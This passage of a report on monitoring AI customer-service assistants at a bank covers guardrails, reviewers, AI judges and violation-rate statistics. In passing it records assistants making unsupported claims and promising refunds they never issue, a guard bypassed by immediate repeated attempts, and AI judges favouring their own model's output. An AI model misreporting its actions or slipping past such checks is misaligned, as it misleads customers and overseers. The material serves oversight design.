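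Some of the errors would annoy a real customer. The Gemini verifier required the single word "yes", so it blocked a change when the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment". The assistant completed that task once in four attempts, although it had succeeded every time without a guard. Verifiers also approved two invalid changes based on unsupported claims by the assistant, one about a gift-card balance and the other about a flight that didn't exist, but the airline's booking software rejected both.

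The checklist also had faults. It stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, covered eight in part and left one out, and it listed a free allowance of three bags instead of four for some passengers. A bank using this method would need the owner of each policy to read the generated list before the bank starts using it.

### PolicyGuide: guiding the whole procedure

PolicyGuard runs only when the assistant tries to change something. If the assistant in the job-loss conversation states the late fee and ends the conversation without calling a tool, the verifier never runs and the missing support options go unnoticed. It also misses cases where the assistant promises a refund but doesn't issue one. A check on single actions also can't enforce steps that come after the last action. In τ²-bench's telecoms policy, for example, the assistant must confirm that a bill shows as paid before telling the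 customer it has been paid.

In August, the same team addressed this problem in *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which states formally that a verifier can guarantee that the assistant follows a procedure only if it runs before every point where the assistant could first depart from that procedure. Blocking a later action cannot undo a step already taken in the wrong order.

PolicyGuide uses a language model to convert the policy into a workflow graph of the steps, decisions and branches for each kind of request. After every customer message, a verifier finds the customer's place in the graph, moves forward to the first step the assistant hasn't completed, and gives the assistant an instruction for that step. If the assistant tries to book a flight immediately, the verifier instructs it to ask for the customer's ID first, then to look up the profile, search for flights and so on.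 PolicyGuide stores each request's position, so a customer can raise a second problem without the assistant losing track of the first.

The next table shows how often GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts, alongside the number of policy requirements that depend on the result of an earlier step.

| Domain | Requirements tied to an order | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
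| Airline | 2 of 43 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 1 of 28 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecoms | 27 of 50 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Almost all of PolicyGuide's advantage over PolicyGuard came from telecoms, where the assistant has to diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and then test the result. The differences in the other two domains could be chance. The telecoms gain may be smaller for other assistants. Without a guard, GPT-5.4 succeeded in only 38.4% of single attempts there, while the strongest models have nearly solved that part of the benchmark, so a guide could improve their results only slightly.

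The map alone did not help much. With the map in its own prompt and no verifier, the assistant succeeded no more often on tasks requiring a permitted change than it did with no guard. On 40 telecoms tasks, the overall success rate was 35.0% with a verifier given the plain policy text and 67.5% with one given the map.

Kang and colleagues also graded the order of steps on those 40 tasks. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of runs reached the right result and followed a correct procedure, compared with 17.5% with no guard and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

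PolicyGuide has two weaknesses that matter for a bank. It gives advice before the assistant replies but does not check the reply, so the assistant may ignore the advice. It also blocks only the first unauthorised account change after each customer message. When the team forced an immediate second attempt in 13 test cases, all 13 went through. A bank would therefore still need a fixed rule for critical requirements such as the identity check.

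Transfers were another source of failure. Of the 18 telecoms runs with the wrong result, ten ended because the guide ordered a transfer when the assistant could have fixed the problem. In the other eight, the assistant said the customer needed a transfer but never made one.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If 0.5% of the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations contain a violation, a check with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would correctly flag about 450 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,990.

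| | Violations | Clean conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Passed | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 450 of the 2,440 alarms are real, or about 18%. Most are false because the check wrongly flags 2% of clean conversations, and there are 199 clean conversations for every violation. If 5% of conversations contained violations, the same check would raise 4,500 real alarms and 1,900 false ones, so about 70% would be real. A supplier's claim that most of its alarms are correct is therefore of little use without the violation rate in its test.

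At the original rate, specificity would have to rise to about 99.5% for half the alarms to be real. The bank could achieve this by raising the score that triggers an alarm, but that would usually lower sensitivity, so more violations would reach customers.

Running several checks makes false alarms more common. For example, a conversation with five customer messages and five replies might pass through ten checks. If each check wrongly blocks 0.5% of clean messages, and the errors are independent, about 4.9% of clean conversations will have at least one false block.

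### What a false block costs

If the bank's check blocked every conversation it flagged, 1,990 customers a month would be refused proper help. Some would rephrase and succeed, some would join the phone queue and others would give up. Transferring all of them to staff at ten minutes each would take about 330 hours of staff time a month and lengthen the queue for customers who need a human.

False blocks may also affect some customers more than others. Customers who write about debt, illness or a death use more of the words that trigger filters, and a classifier may misread someone writing in a second language. The Consumer Duty bans unreasonable barriers to support and requires firms to compare groups of customers, so the bank should check whether its guardrails block vulnerable customers more often than others.

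Very strict permissions can block most attacks, but they can also keep assistants from completing ordinary tasks. In their attack test, Sankar and colleagues set LeanGuard to let assistants read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, while the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

A bank can reduce the harm from false alarms by choosing a milder response. A false alarm that triggers a rewrite delays the customer by a few seconds, while one that triggers a refusal may deny them a payment pause. The message sent to the assistant after a block also affects how often it completes its task. On τ²-bench, LeanGuard lowered task success from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% when it reported only that the action had not gone through. When it identified the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, and the drop from the unguarded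 rate could be due to chance.

The bank also has to decide what happens when a check can't be completed. LeanGuard blocks an action if the evidence is missing, while PolicyGuide lets the conversation continue if its verifier fails. Blocking is safer for a payment, but blocking every reply during an outage would shut down the service. Pal and colleagues report that 2.1% of Uber's production prompts are too long for the guardrail, which rejects them without classifying them. At a bank, the longest messages might come from the customers with the most complicated problems.

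### Delay and computing

The more of the conversation a check reads, and the more it writes in response, the longer the customer waits.

| System | When it runs | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Each tool call | About 3 microseconds |
| Persona Guardrail | Each message and reply | About 20 to 25 milliseconds at the median |
| PolicyGuard | Each account change | About 8 to 19 seconds at the median, depending on the model |
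| PolicyGuide | Each customer message | Whole conversation takes 5.5 to 5.8 times as long |

Uber's check is fast because the model writes a single token and the server reuses its earlier processing of the instructions, which make up about 93% of the input. The reported latency excludes network delays. Pal and colleagues rejected a smaller, faster model because it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate messages.

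With GPT-5.4, PolicyGuard added roughly US$1,100 per 100,000 conversations. PolicyGuide added $34,000 to $56,000 for the same number, and lengthened simulated conversations from less than a minute to three to four minutes. Using a smaller verifier cut PolicyGuard's median delay per check from 7.9 to 2.6 seconds but halved PolicyGuard's 12-point gain.

Slower checks don't always produce better results. Yu and colleagues built their own PolicyGuard-style verifier and compared it with NOMOS's fixed rules on airline tasks. Success rates did not differ significantly, but conversations with the verifier took 74% longer. A bank could therefore use fixed rules wherever the evidence is in its records, and reserve checks that read the conversation for consent, promises and signs of vulnerability.

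### What block logs leave out

Every block leaves a record, so the number of blocks is easy to report to a board. The records can show which rules fire most, whether an attack is under way and what blocked customers did next, but the number of blocks is not a violation rate. Pal and colleagues warn that allow and block rates don't show how often a guardrail is wrong, because measuring that requires examples whose correct answers someone has established independently.

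Suppose the bank's blocks fall from 2,440 to 1,800 in a month. The assistant may have improved, customers may have started phrasing their problems in ways the check misses, or an engineer may have changed the threshold. Repeated attempts also inflate the count. In the LeanGuard tests, one small model made 271 blocked requests for 141 different actions.

Staff can review the 2,440 flagged conversations and learn that 450 contained violations. They can't calculate the check's sensitivity from this review alone, because sensitivity also depends on the 50 violations the check missed. Those are among the 97,560 conversations that passed, about one in every 1,950. A random sample of 1,000 passed conversations would have a 60% chance of containing no missed violations.

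The bank can improve a guardrail before it affects anyone by running it in shadow mode, where it records its results on live conversations but blocks nothing. Uber does this with every new version and investigates any disagreement between the new and old versions. This comparison won't reveal a violation that both versions miss, so the bank can find it only by examining conversations that no check has flagged.

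## Reviewing conversations afterwards: records, people and AI judges

A bank can still find a violation that got past its guardrails, provided it kept a good enough record.

### What the record must contain

A transcript alone can hide a violation, as the failed payment-date change showed, so a full review needs all of the following.

| Record | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every message, with its time and sender | What the customer had said before each reply |
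| Exact model version and settings | Whether a fault began when the model changed |
| Version of the system prompt | Which instructions the assistant had that day |
| Retrieved passages | Whether a wrong fee came from an old document or from the model |
| Tool calls, with the details sent and the results | Whether the payment date really moved |
| Who started each action | Whether the customer or the assistant made a change |
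| Drafts that a guardrail blocked or changed | Whether the guardrail was right |
| Hand-offs offered, accepted and completed, with waiting times | Whether the customer reached a person |

The bank should store copies of the retrieved passages, not links, because someone may edit the help page before the review. It should also record the model's exact version number, since a supplier may use the same general name for a newer model.

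These records are personal data, and UK data protection law lets the bank keep only what it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The law sets no fixed period, so the bank has to choose one and justify it. Customers can usually take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service up to six years after the event, which is a reason to keep records that long. In the United States, securities brokers must keep business communications for at least three years. According to a legal memo on Mondaq, American regulators apply the same record-keeping duties whether a person or an AI system does the work.

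Information about health needs a further legal justification, and customers often volunteer it. The bank can reduce the exposure of personal information by replacing names and account numbers with codes before anyone reads a conversation, but this can remove evidence. For example, if a code has replaced an email address, a reviewer can't tell whether the assistant sent a loan statement to the right accountant, so software should compare the address with the accountant's before replacing it. If another company hosts the AI judge, the bank also needs a contract limiting what that company may do with the transcripts.

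### Scorecards and agreement between reviewers

Human reviewers can read a random or a targeted sample of conversations. A random sample lets the bank estimate how often violations happen, and the next section covers how large it should be. Reviewers find more violations per hour in a targeted sample, such as conversations where the customer gave up in the hand-off queue. The bank should report the two samples separately because the targeted one would exaggerate the violation rate.

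The reviewer fills in a scorecard with one question for each check that applies. They answer yes, no or not applicable, and note the message that decided each answer.

The bank calibrates its reviewers by having two of them grade the same conversations separately and then discuss the differences. Some differences are mistakes by a reviewer, but others arise because the check is vague, and its owner then rewrites the instructions.

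The share of conversations on which reviewers agree is misleading when violations are rare, because two reviewers who passed everything without reading would agree every time. Cohen's kappa, the agreement score mentioned earlier, corrects for this. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, grade the same 200 conversations.

| | B: violation | B: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
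| A: pass | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

They agree on 186 of the 200, or 93%. A records violations in 10% of conversations and B in 9%, so if each had handed out verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.91 = 82.8%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

κ = (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) = 0.59

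This is much less impressive than 93%. Of the 26 conversations that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only 12.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If both reviewers had recorded violations in half the conversations, 93% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.86. *PreScam* (2026), a study of scam conversations, reports 92% agreement between an AI judge and a person, with a kappa of 0.77. The kappa was this high because the two verdicts were more evenly split than in the bank's example.

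Written criteria can raise agreement considerably. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had pairs of AI models grade how much medical details mattered. Agreement (kappa) was 0.18 without written criteria and 0.66 with them, but the two comparisons used different models and details, which may explain part of the gain.

### How people miss rare errors

Reviewers can agree perfectly and still miss the same violations. Psychologists have studied how people miss rare targets mainly with pictures, such as X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

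*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Radiologists and airport screeners were affected about as much as novices, so hiring experienced reviewers may not solve the problem.

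The effect is probably smaller in a bank than in these experiments. It was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and transcript reviewers seldom get that feedback. Small studies also tended to report the largest effects, which may have inflated the average. Checking a conversation against a list of questions also differs from scanning a picture.

A study of doctors is closer to the bank's situation. In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, and four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Rarity can't be the main reason they missed them, since 22% of the drafts contained errors. The doctors probably missed the errors because the drafts read so well, and 90%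 of the doctors rated the drafts trustworthy.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) similarly found that 36 people supervising an AI agent on programming tasks were often highly confident while missing defects, partly because they made general checks that could not have exposed the fault. A scorecard helps by making the reviewer look for something specific.

Adding known targets has helped people find rare ones in experiments, while many other remedies have failed, including making people wait before answering and filming them at work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T, and the students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. In a second experiment with two kinds of target,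 the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images to train and test their screeners.

The bank could likewise add invented violations to the reviewers' queue and record how many each reviewer catches. If the invented violations are all blatant falsehoods, reviewers may get no better at noticing indirect signs that a customer is vulnerable. The method is also not clearly better than having two people read everything, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve detection compared with double reading. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports other suggestions from the consultant Leigh Coney, such as rotating the work between teams and analysing errors that reviewers missed.

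### Building an AI judge

An AI judge can read every conversation without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. For its check on wording, the bank would tell the judge when the check applies and have it answer two questions: does a reply make clear that a payment pause exists, and does a reply make clear that reduced payments exist?

For each question, the judge first copies the sentence that supports its answer. Ordinary code checks that this sentence is in the transcript, because a language model can invent a quotation. The judge then gives a verdict of pass, fail, not applicable or unclear. A person reviews the unclear cases.

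Before relying on the judge, the bank has to compare its labels with those of experts. Two experts separately label several hundred real conversations, then settle their disagreements. The set should contain many known violations, since a random sample would include too few to measure the judge's sensitivity and the experts might overlook some of those. The bank uses part of the set to improve the judge's instructions and keeps the rest for a final test.

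A firm should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each check, because the average can be good even when one check doesn't work. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three models voted on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their agreement with experts' verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 between criteria.

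High agreement between an AI judge and a person also means little if the sample is small. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84 on simulated airline conversations, but this comes from 42 decisions in ten conversations.

The software around the judge needs testing too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an AI observer that developers built to criticise their system's output each day. The observer found real faults, but it also reported a truncation that hadn't happened, because of a flaw in how it sampled the output.

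### How accurate AI judges are

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI judges find policy violations in 318 simulated contact-centre conversations. Privacy rules and cost make real conversations hard to label, so they created the violations themselves. They replaced some of the assistant's rules with subtly wrong versions, let it follow them, and recorded which replies broke the original policy.

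The table shows the results for insurance. A judge got a clean reply right only if it also named the rule that applied.

| Judge | Clean replies right | Violating replies caught | Whole conversations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 95.3% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on the task | 89.1% | 86.6% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 83.9% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.7% | 88.9% | 28.8% |
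| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 48.6% | 32.0% | 1.7% |

The last column understates the judges' ability. A judge got credit for a conversation only if it assessed every reply correctly, and the insurance conversations averaged almost 18 turns. If its errors were independent, a judge that assessed 95% of replies correctly would get all 18 right in only about 40% of conversations. A bank mostly needs to know whether a conversation contains a violation, which is easier to judge. The violations were also unusually hard to find, because the team kept the altered rules whose effects another AI judge had failed to notice.

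The small Qwen model's improvement is useful to a bank that wants to keep transcripts on its own computers. The model also did well in insurance and healthcare, despite being trained only on airline conversations.

GPT-5 marked some compliant replies as violations and missed some actual violations. It sometimes marked a reply as a violation for not using the exact wording of a rule that allowed a paraphrase. In the airline conversations, it often passed behaviour that only resembled what the policy required, such as continuing the conversation instead of transferring the customer to a human.

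**Omissions.** AI judges are much worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. Fox and colleagues tested this on AI-written medical notes by removing a fact from some and adding or altering one in others. Eight judge designs then scored each flawed note and its correct version. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the two apart when a fact had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one had been removed. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote changed how often they flagged notes but did not make them usefully better at finding omissions.

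Having the judge list the facts in the original consultation and check the note for each one helped, but it still missed most notes with omissions. One version caught 24.6% of them, with false alarms on 2.7% of correct notes, and another caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. The bank's task should be easier because its policy already lists what a reply must include. The bank can ask the judge a specific question, such as "Does the reply mention the payment pause?", instead of "Did the assistant leave out anything important?", which is the kind of question on which the medical judges did poorly.

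A rule's wording also affects an AI judge's accuracy. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, gave a fairly small model the full records of simulated telecoms conversations and asked whether each one broke a rule. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that the model rates a random violating record as more suspicious than a random clean one. AUC was 0.971 when the rule named the forbidden tool and 0.816 when it described the same action in plain words.

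AI judges can be lenient. They tend to reward length and polish, and assistants write fluently even when they are wrong. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports that a GPT-5.4 judge gave a student policy assistant an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while human raters gave it 1.24. Agreement between the judge and the raters (kappa) was 0.40 on whether the documents supported an answer, but only 0.14 on whether the answer was correct.

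An AI judge may also favour text from the model it runs on, or from that model's family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify, such as whether a reply contained commas. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion when the output was their own.

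In a coding test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake when judging its own output as when judging unrelated models' output. It was also the most accurate judge in that test, getting 97% of verdicts right, so the ratio probably compares two small error rates. In the test that included the comma rule, the bias was statistically clear for only two judges.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding which model wrote an answer removed only about 8% of the bias in medical evaluations. Pombal and colleagues reduced the bias by taking a majority vote among judges from five model families, but did not eliminate it. A bank should therefore choose a judge from a different model family than its assistant, and still compare the judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers.

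### Reading each record once

Suppose that in June the bank learns that its assistant has emailed loan statements to addresses that customers never mentioned. Nobody had written a check for this, so the bank has to search five months of records, a total of 500,000 conversations. If it finds another problem in July, it has to search them all again.

In October, Nagarajan and colleagues proposed a way to check new rules without rereading the original records. A "writer" model reads each record once, without access to any policy, and produces a ledger, which is a short factual account of each action with its recipient, amount and result. For each new rule, a "reader" model then checks only the ledger.

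A test on 900 records from three benchmarks, including τ-bench and τ²-bench, compared ledgers with full records, using the same model to read both. Ledgers gave significantly more accurate results on four of eight sets of rules, with no significant difference on the other four. For rules that combined several facts, such as a ban on emailing an address absent from the user's messages, AUC was 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full records. Adding the full record back to the ledger lowered accuracy on these rules. Ledgers probably help because they place each action next to its details and leave out most of the rest.

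The savings depend on the length of the records and the number of checks. The table gives the number of tokens processed for each record, including those used to write the ledger.

| Records | Checks | With a ledger | Rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long office tasks | 1 | 34,000 | 30,100 |
| Long office tasks | 8 | 45,000 to 50,000 | 240,000 |
| τ-bench customer service | 7 | 13,300 to 13,700 | 29,700 |

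The ledger became cheaper at the second or third check. The bank's savings should be closer to those on τ-bench, because its conversations are also fairly short. If the bank already has all its rules, it can check them together in one reading, which removes most of the ledger's advantage.

Ledgers suit checks on actions better than checks on language. On two rules that required judging what a message said, AUC was 0.127 lower with ledgers than with full records, so the bank's checks on wording and vulnerability still need the transcript. Some ledgers also didn't record who had taken an action, the customer or the assistant, which caused false alarms. On τ-bench, a simple program that listed the tool calls did slightly better than the ledger on rules about a single action (AUC 0.963 against 0.938), but was no better than chance on rules that combined several facts.

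A ledger search can narrow down the records but can't settle a case. On the office tasks, the reader caught 60% of violations of the combined rules with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. A 10% false-alarm rate could give the bank nearly 10,000 false alarms for each month of conversations, so it would need to reread the flagged records in full. It also has to keep the originals, because every later check of a ledger will miss any fact the ledger left out. Ledgers contain personal data too, so the same access limits and deletion dates should apply to them.

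### Breeden's case against human monitoring

Most organisations still rely on people to check AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The Mondaq memo treats human oversight as fundamental to AI governance for American brokers, with a qualified person reviewing AI-assisted work before anyone uses it.

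The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It requires firms to choose competent people for this and warns about relying too much on a system's output. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* therefore goes a little too far in objecting that the Act does not address whether these people will have the necessary skill, attention or motivation. But the Act doesn't require firms to measure how many errors those people catch. WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks use tools to monitor whether their human checks work.

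Joseph Breeden, who runs an analytics company and leads an association of model risk managers, considers reliance on human monitoring a fallacy. His *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025) argues that people's attention fades during repetitive work, that they miss errors they expect to be rare, and that they come to trust a system that is usually right. He proposes an AI overseer that checks a sample of the assistant's messages against a list of assertions, statements that must be true if a message complies. The overseer archives the compliant messages and passes the doubtful ones to people. His shorter article, *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services* (2025), adds that the same overseer could check human agents, so that a firm could compare their failure rate with the assistant's.

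The research on rare targets supports this division of labour. If the overseer were as accurate as the check in the previous section's example, violations would make up 18% of what people read instead of 0.5%. Reviewers would then be less likely to expect every conversation to be clean. At five minutes each, the 2,440 flagged conversations would take about 200 hours a month.

How much work people must review depends a lot on how well the overseer picks the doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

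Breeden also argues that assertions prevent the overseer from sharing the assistant's biases, because people, not the model, decide what compliance means. Specific requirements make judges more accurate, as Liu and colleagues showed with their handling contracts. But Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured their own output even on criteria that left nothing to interpret, so assertions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Breeden's shorter article gives no figure for how many violations the overseer would miss.

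Those misses are the main weakness of the proposal, since people see only what the overseer passes to them. In the example, 50 violations a month would go to the archive without anyone seeing them. An overseer also checks only the assertions that someone thought to write. The system in *When Errors Become Narratives* had 4,286 automated tests and 827 governance checks, and nearly all passed during most of the failures its developers studied. The most productive way to find those failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would.

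Reviewers may also defer to the overseer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI system's suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A bank reviewer who sees "fail: support options missing" above a transcript may confirm the verdict without reading the transcript properly. The bank can reduce this risk by hiding the overseer's verdict until the reviewer has recorded their own, and by mixing unflagged conversations into the queue.

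*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which examines doctors working with AI, argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first. People seem to catch omissions that AI judges miss. In tests by Fox and colleagues, AI judges hardly noticed omissions, whereas doctors in a study they cite caught omissions about as often as other errors. Human reviewers may therefore be most useful reading a random sample of the conversations that the overseer passed, particularly to check whether the assistant told customers everything it should have.

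Some regulators also doubt that checking individual outputs is enough. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which they use generative AI. At the bank, that person would need to know how many violations the overseer and the reviewers each miss.

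## Estimating violation rates and spotting change

The person responsible for the whole process also needs to know how many violations reach customers each month and whether the number is rising. The bank can estimate this from conversations people have read, from an AI judge's verdicts, or both. When only 0.5% of conversations contain a violation, the error in the estimate can easily exceed the rate itself.

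### Why small samples mislead

Suppose 0.5% of the month's 100,000 conversations contain a violation, and reviewers read 300 drawn at random. They will find 1.5 violations on average, but individual samples vary widely. The chance of finding none is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, and the chance of finding three or more, which would suggest a rate of at least 1%, is about 19%. If two teams drew separate samples in the same month, one might report no violations while the other reported twice the true rate.

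Under the rule of three, if n randomly chosen conversations contain no violation, the bank can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for a sample of 300. This is because, if the rate were 1%, the probability of finding no violation in 300 conversations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A sample of 300 with no violations is therefore good evidence against rates above 1%, but it can't show that the rate is below 0.5%.

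Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and extends it to safety tests of AI models. Kaur calculates that 458 clean trials multiply the odds of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by ten. By the same formula, an equal shift in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% takes about 4,600 clean trials.

The limit is also higher for small groups of customers. If only 60 of the 300 conversations came from customers in financial difficulty, the rate for that group could still be as high as about 5%. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to subgroups such as age bands, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that anyone reporting zero events should also ask how thoroughly the investigators looked.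 If the bank's reviewers miss a third of violations, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% even with a clean sample of 300.

The usual margin of error for a rate p found in n conversations, ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), hides this uncertainty because it is zero when reviewers find no violations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for small samples, including the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 0 to 1.3% for no violations in 300 conversations. They also warn that the usual formula treats every observation as independent. Twenty conversations that failed because of one faulty help page give the bank less information about its overall violation rate than twenty unrelated failures would.

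A sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about 15 violations and give a Wilson interval of 0.3% to 0.8%. Reading the sample at five minutes per conversation would take 250 hours. Narrowing the margin of error to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 19,000 conversations and 1,600 hours, so the bank has good reason to seek a more efficient method.

### Reading more of the risky conversations

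Reviewers can save effort by reading a larger share of the conversations most likely to go wrong. Suppose software flags 10,000 conversations in which the customer mentions money trouble or asks for a change to their account. Reviewers read 1,200 of these and 1,800 of the other 90,000.

| Group | Conversations | Read | Violations found | Conversations each one represents | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
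| Higher risk | 10,000 | 1,200 | 36 | 8.33 | 300 |
| Other | 90,000 | 1,800 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 40 | | 500 |

Reviewers found violations in 40 of the 3,000 sampled conversations, or 1.3%. The sample over-represents risky conversations, so the bank weights each conversation by the number it represents, which is one divided by its chance of selection. The weighted estimate is 500 violations in 100,000 conversations, or 0.5%.

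The margin of error is about ±0.22 percentage points, compared with ±0.25 for a purely random sample of the same size. A random sample would need about 4,000 conversations to match that margin. The bank also gets 36 violations from the higher-risk group to study, and a separate estimate of 3% for that group, give or take one percentage point. The other group needs care because each violation found there adds 50 to the estimated total. The bank still has to sample that group, since weighting can't account for conversations that had no chance of selection.

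Pinterest uses this approach to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year. The system selects posts with a probability based on their views and a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and a language model then labels them. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

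A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the weights correct for whatever sampling probabilities the system used. When Dobi and colleagues made the score progressively worse in a simulation, the estimates stayed accurate on average, but their margins widened by 27% and then 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also reduced precision. Sampling in proportion to the score cut the margin by 46%, but sampling in proportion to its fourth power produced a margin 2.9 times as wide as proportional sampling did, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

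### Correcting for the judge's errors

An AI judge can read all 100,000 conversations, which removes the sampling problem but adds the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity and flags 2.44% of the conversations. Most of these flags are false alarms, and the flagged share is nearly five times the true violation rate of 0.5%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. It starts from the two sources of flags, real violations that the judge catches and clean conversations that it wrongly flags:

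flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate

The true rate is therefore:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the bank, this is (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0044 / 0.88, or 0.5%.

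The estimate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the bank assumed a specificity of 99%, the same flagged share would give 0.0144 / 0.89, or 1.6%, so an error of one percentage point would more than triple the estimate. Assuming 97% would give a negative rate, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters much less here, as assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimate only to 0.56%.

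The bank can't easily measure the judge's specificity precisely enough. Checking the judge against 3,000 clean conversations would establish a specificity of 98% only to within about half a point, which is as large as the violation rate the bank wants to estimate. For the same reason, Pinterest writes its judge's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. Dobi and colleagues report uncorrected figures unless the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate or the judge's bias is large enough to look like a real trend. The bank's false-alarm rate of 2% is about four fifths of its measured rate.

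### Combining many AI verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample that the judge has also labelled, and the bank subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its overall figure. Counting a violation as 1 and a clean conversation as 0, the formula is:

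estimate = judge's rate on the unlabelled conversations − average of (judge's verdict − human verdict) in the labelled sample

Suppose that people read 3,000 random conversations and find 15 violations, while the judge flags 75 of the same conversations. The judge's rate exceeds the human rate by (75 − 15) / 3,000, or 2.0 percentage points. If the judge flagged 2.44% of the month's remaining conversations, subtracting this difference gives an estimated violation rate of 0.44%. This is slightly below the 0.5% that people found because, by chance, the judge flagged a larger share of the sample (2.5%) than of the remaining conversations.

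But this adjustment is too large, since it counts each extra flag as a whole violation when only about 18% of flags are real. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a number, λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

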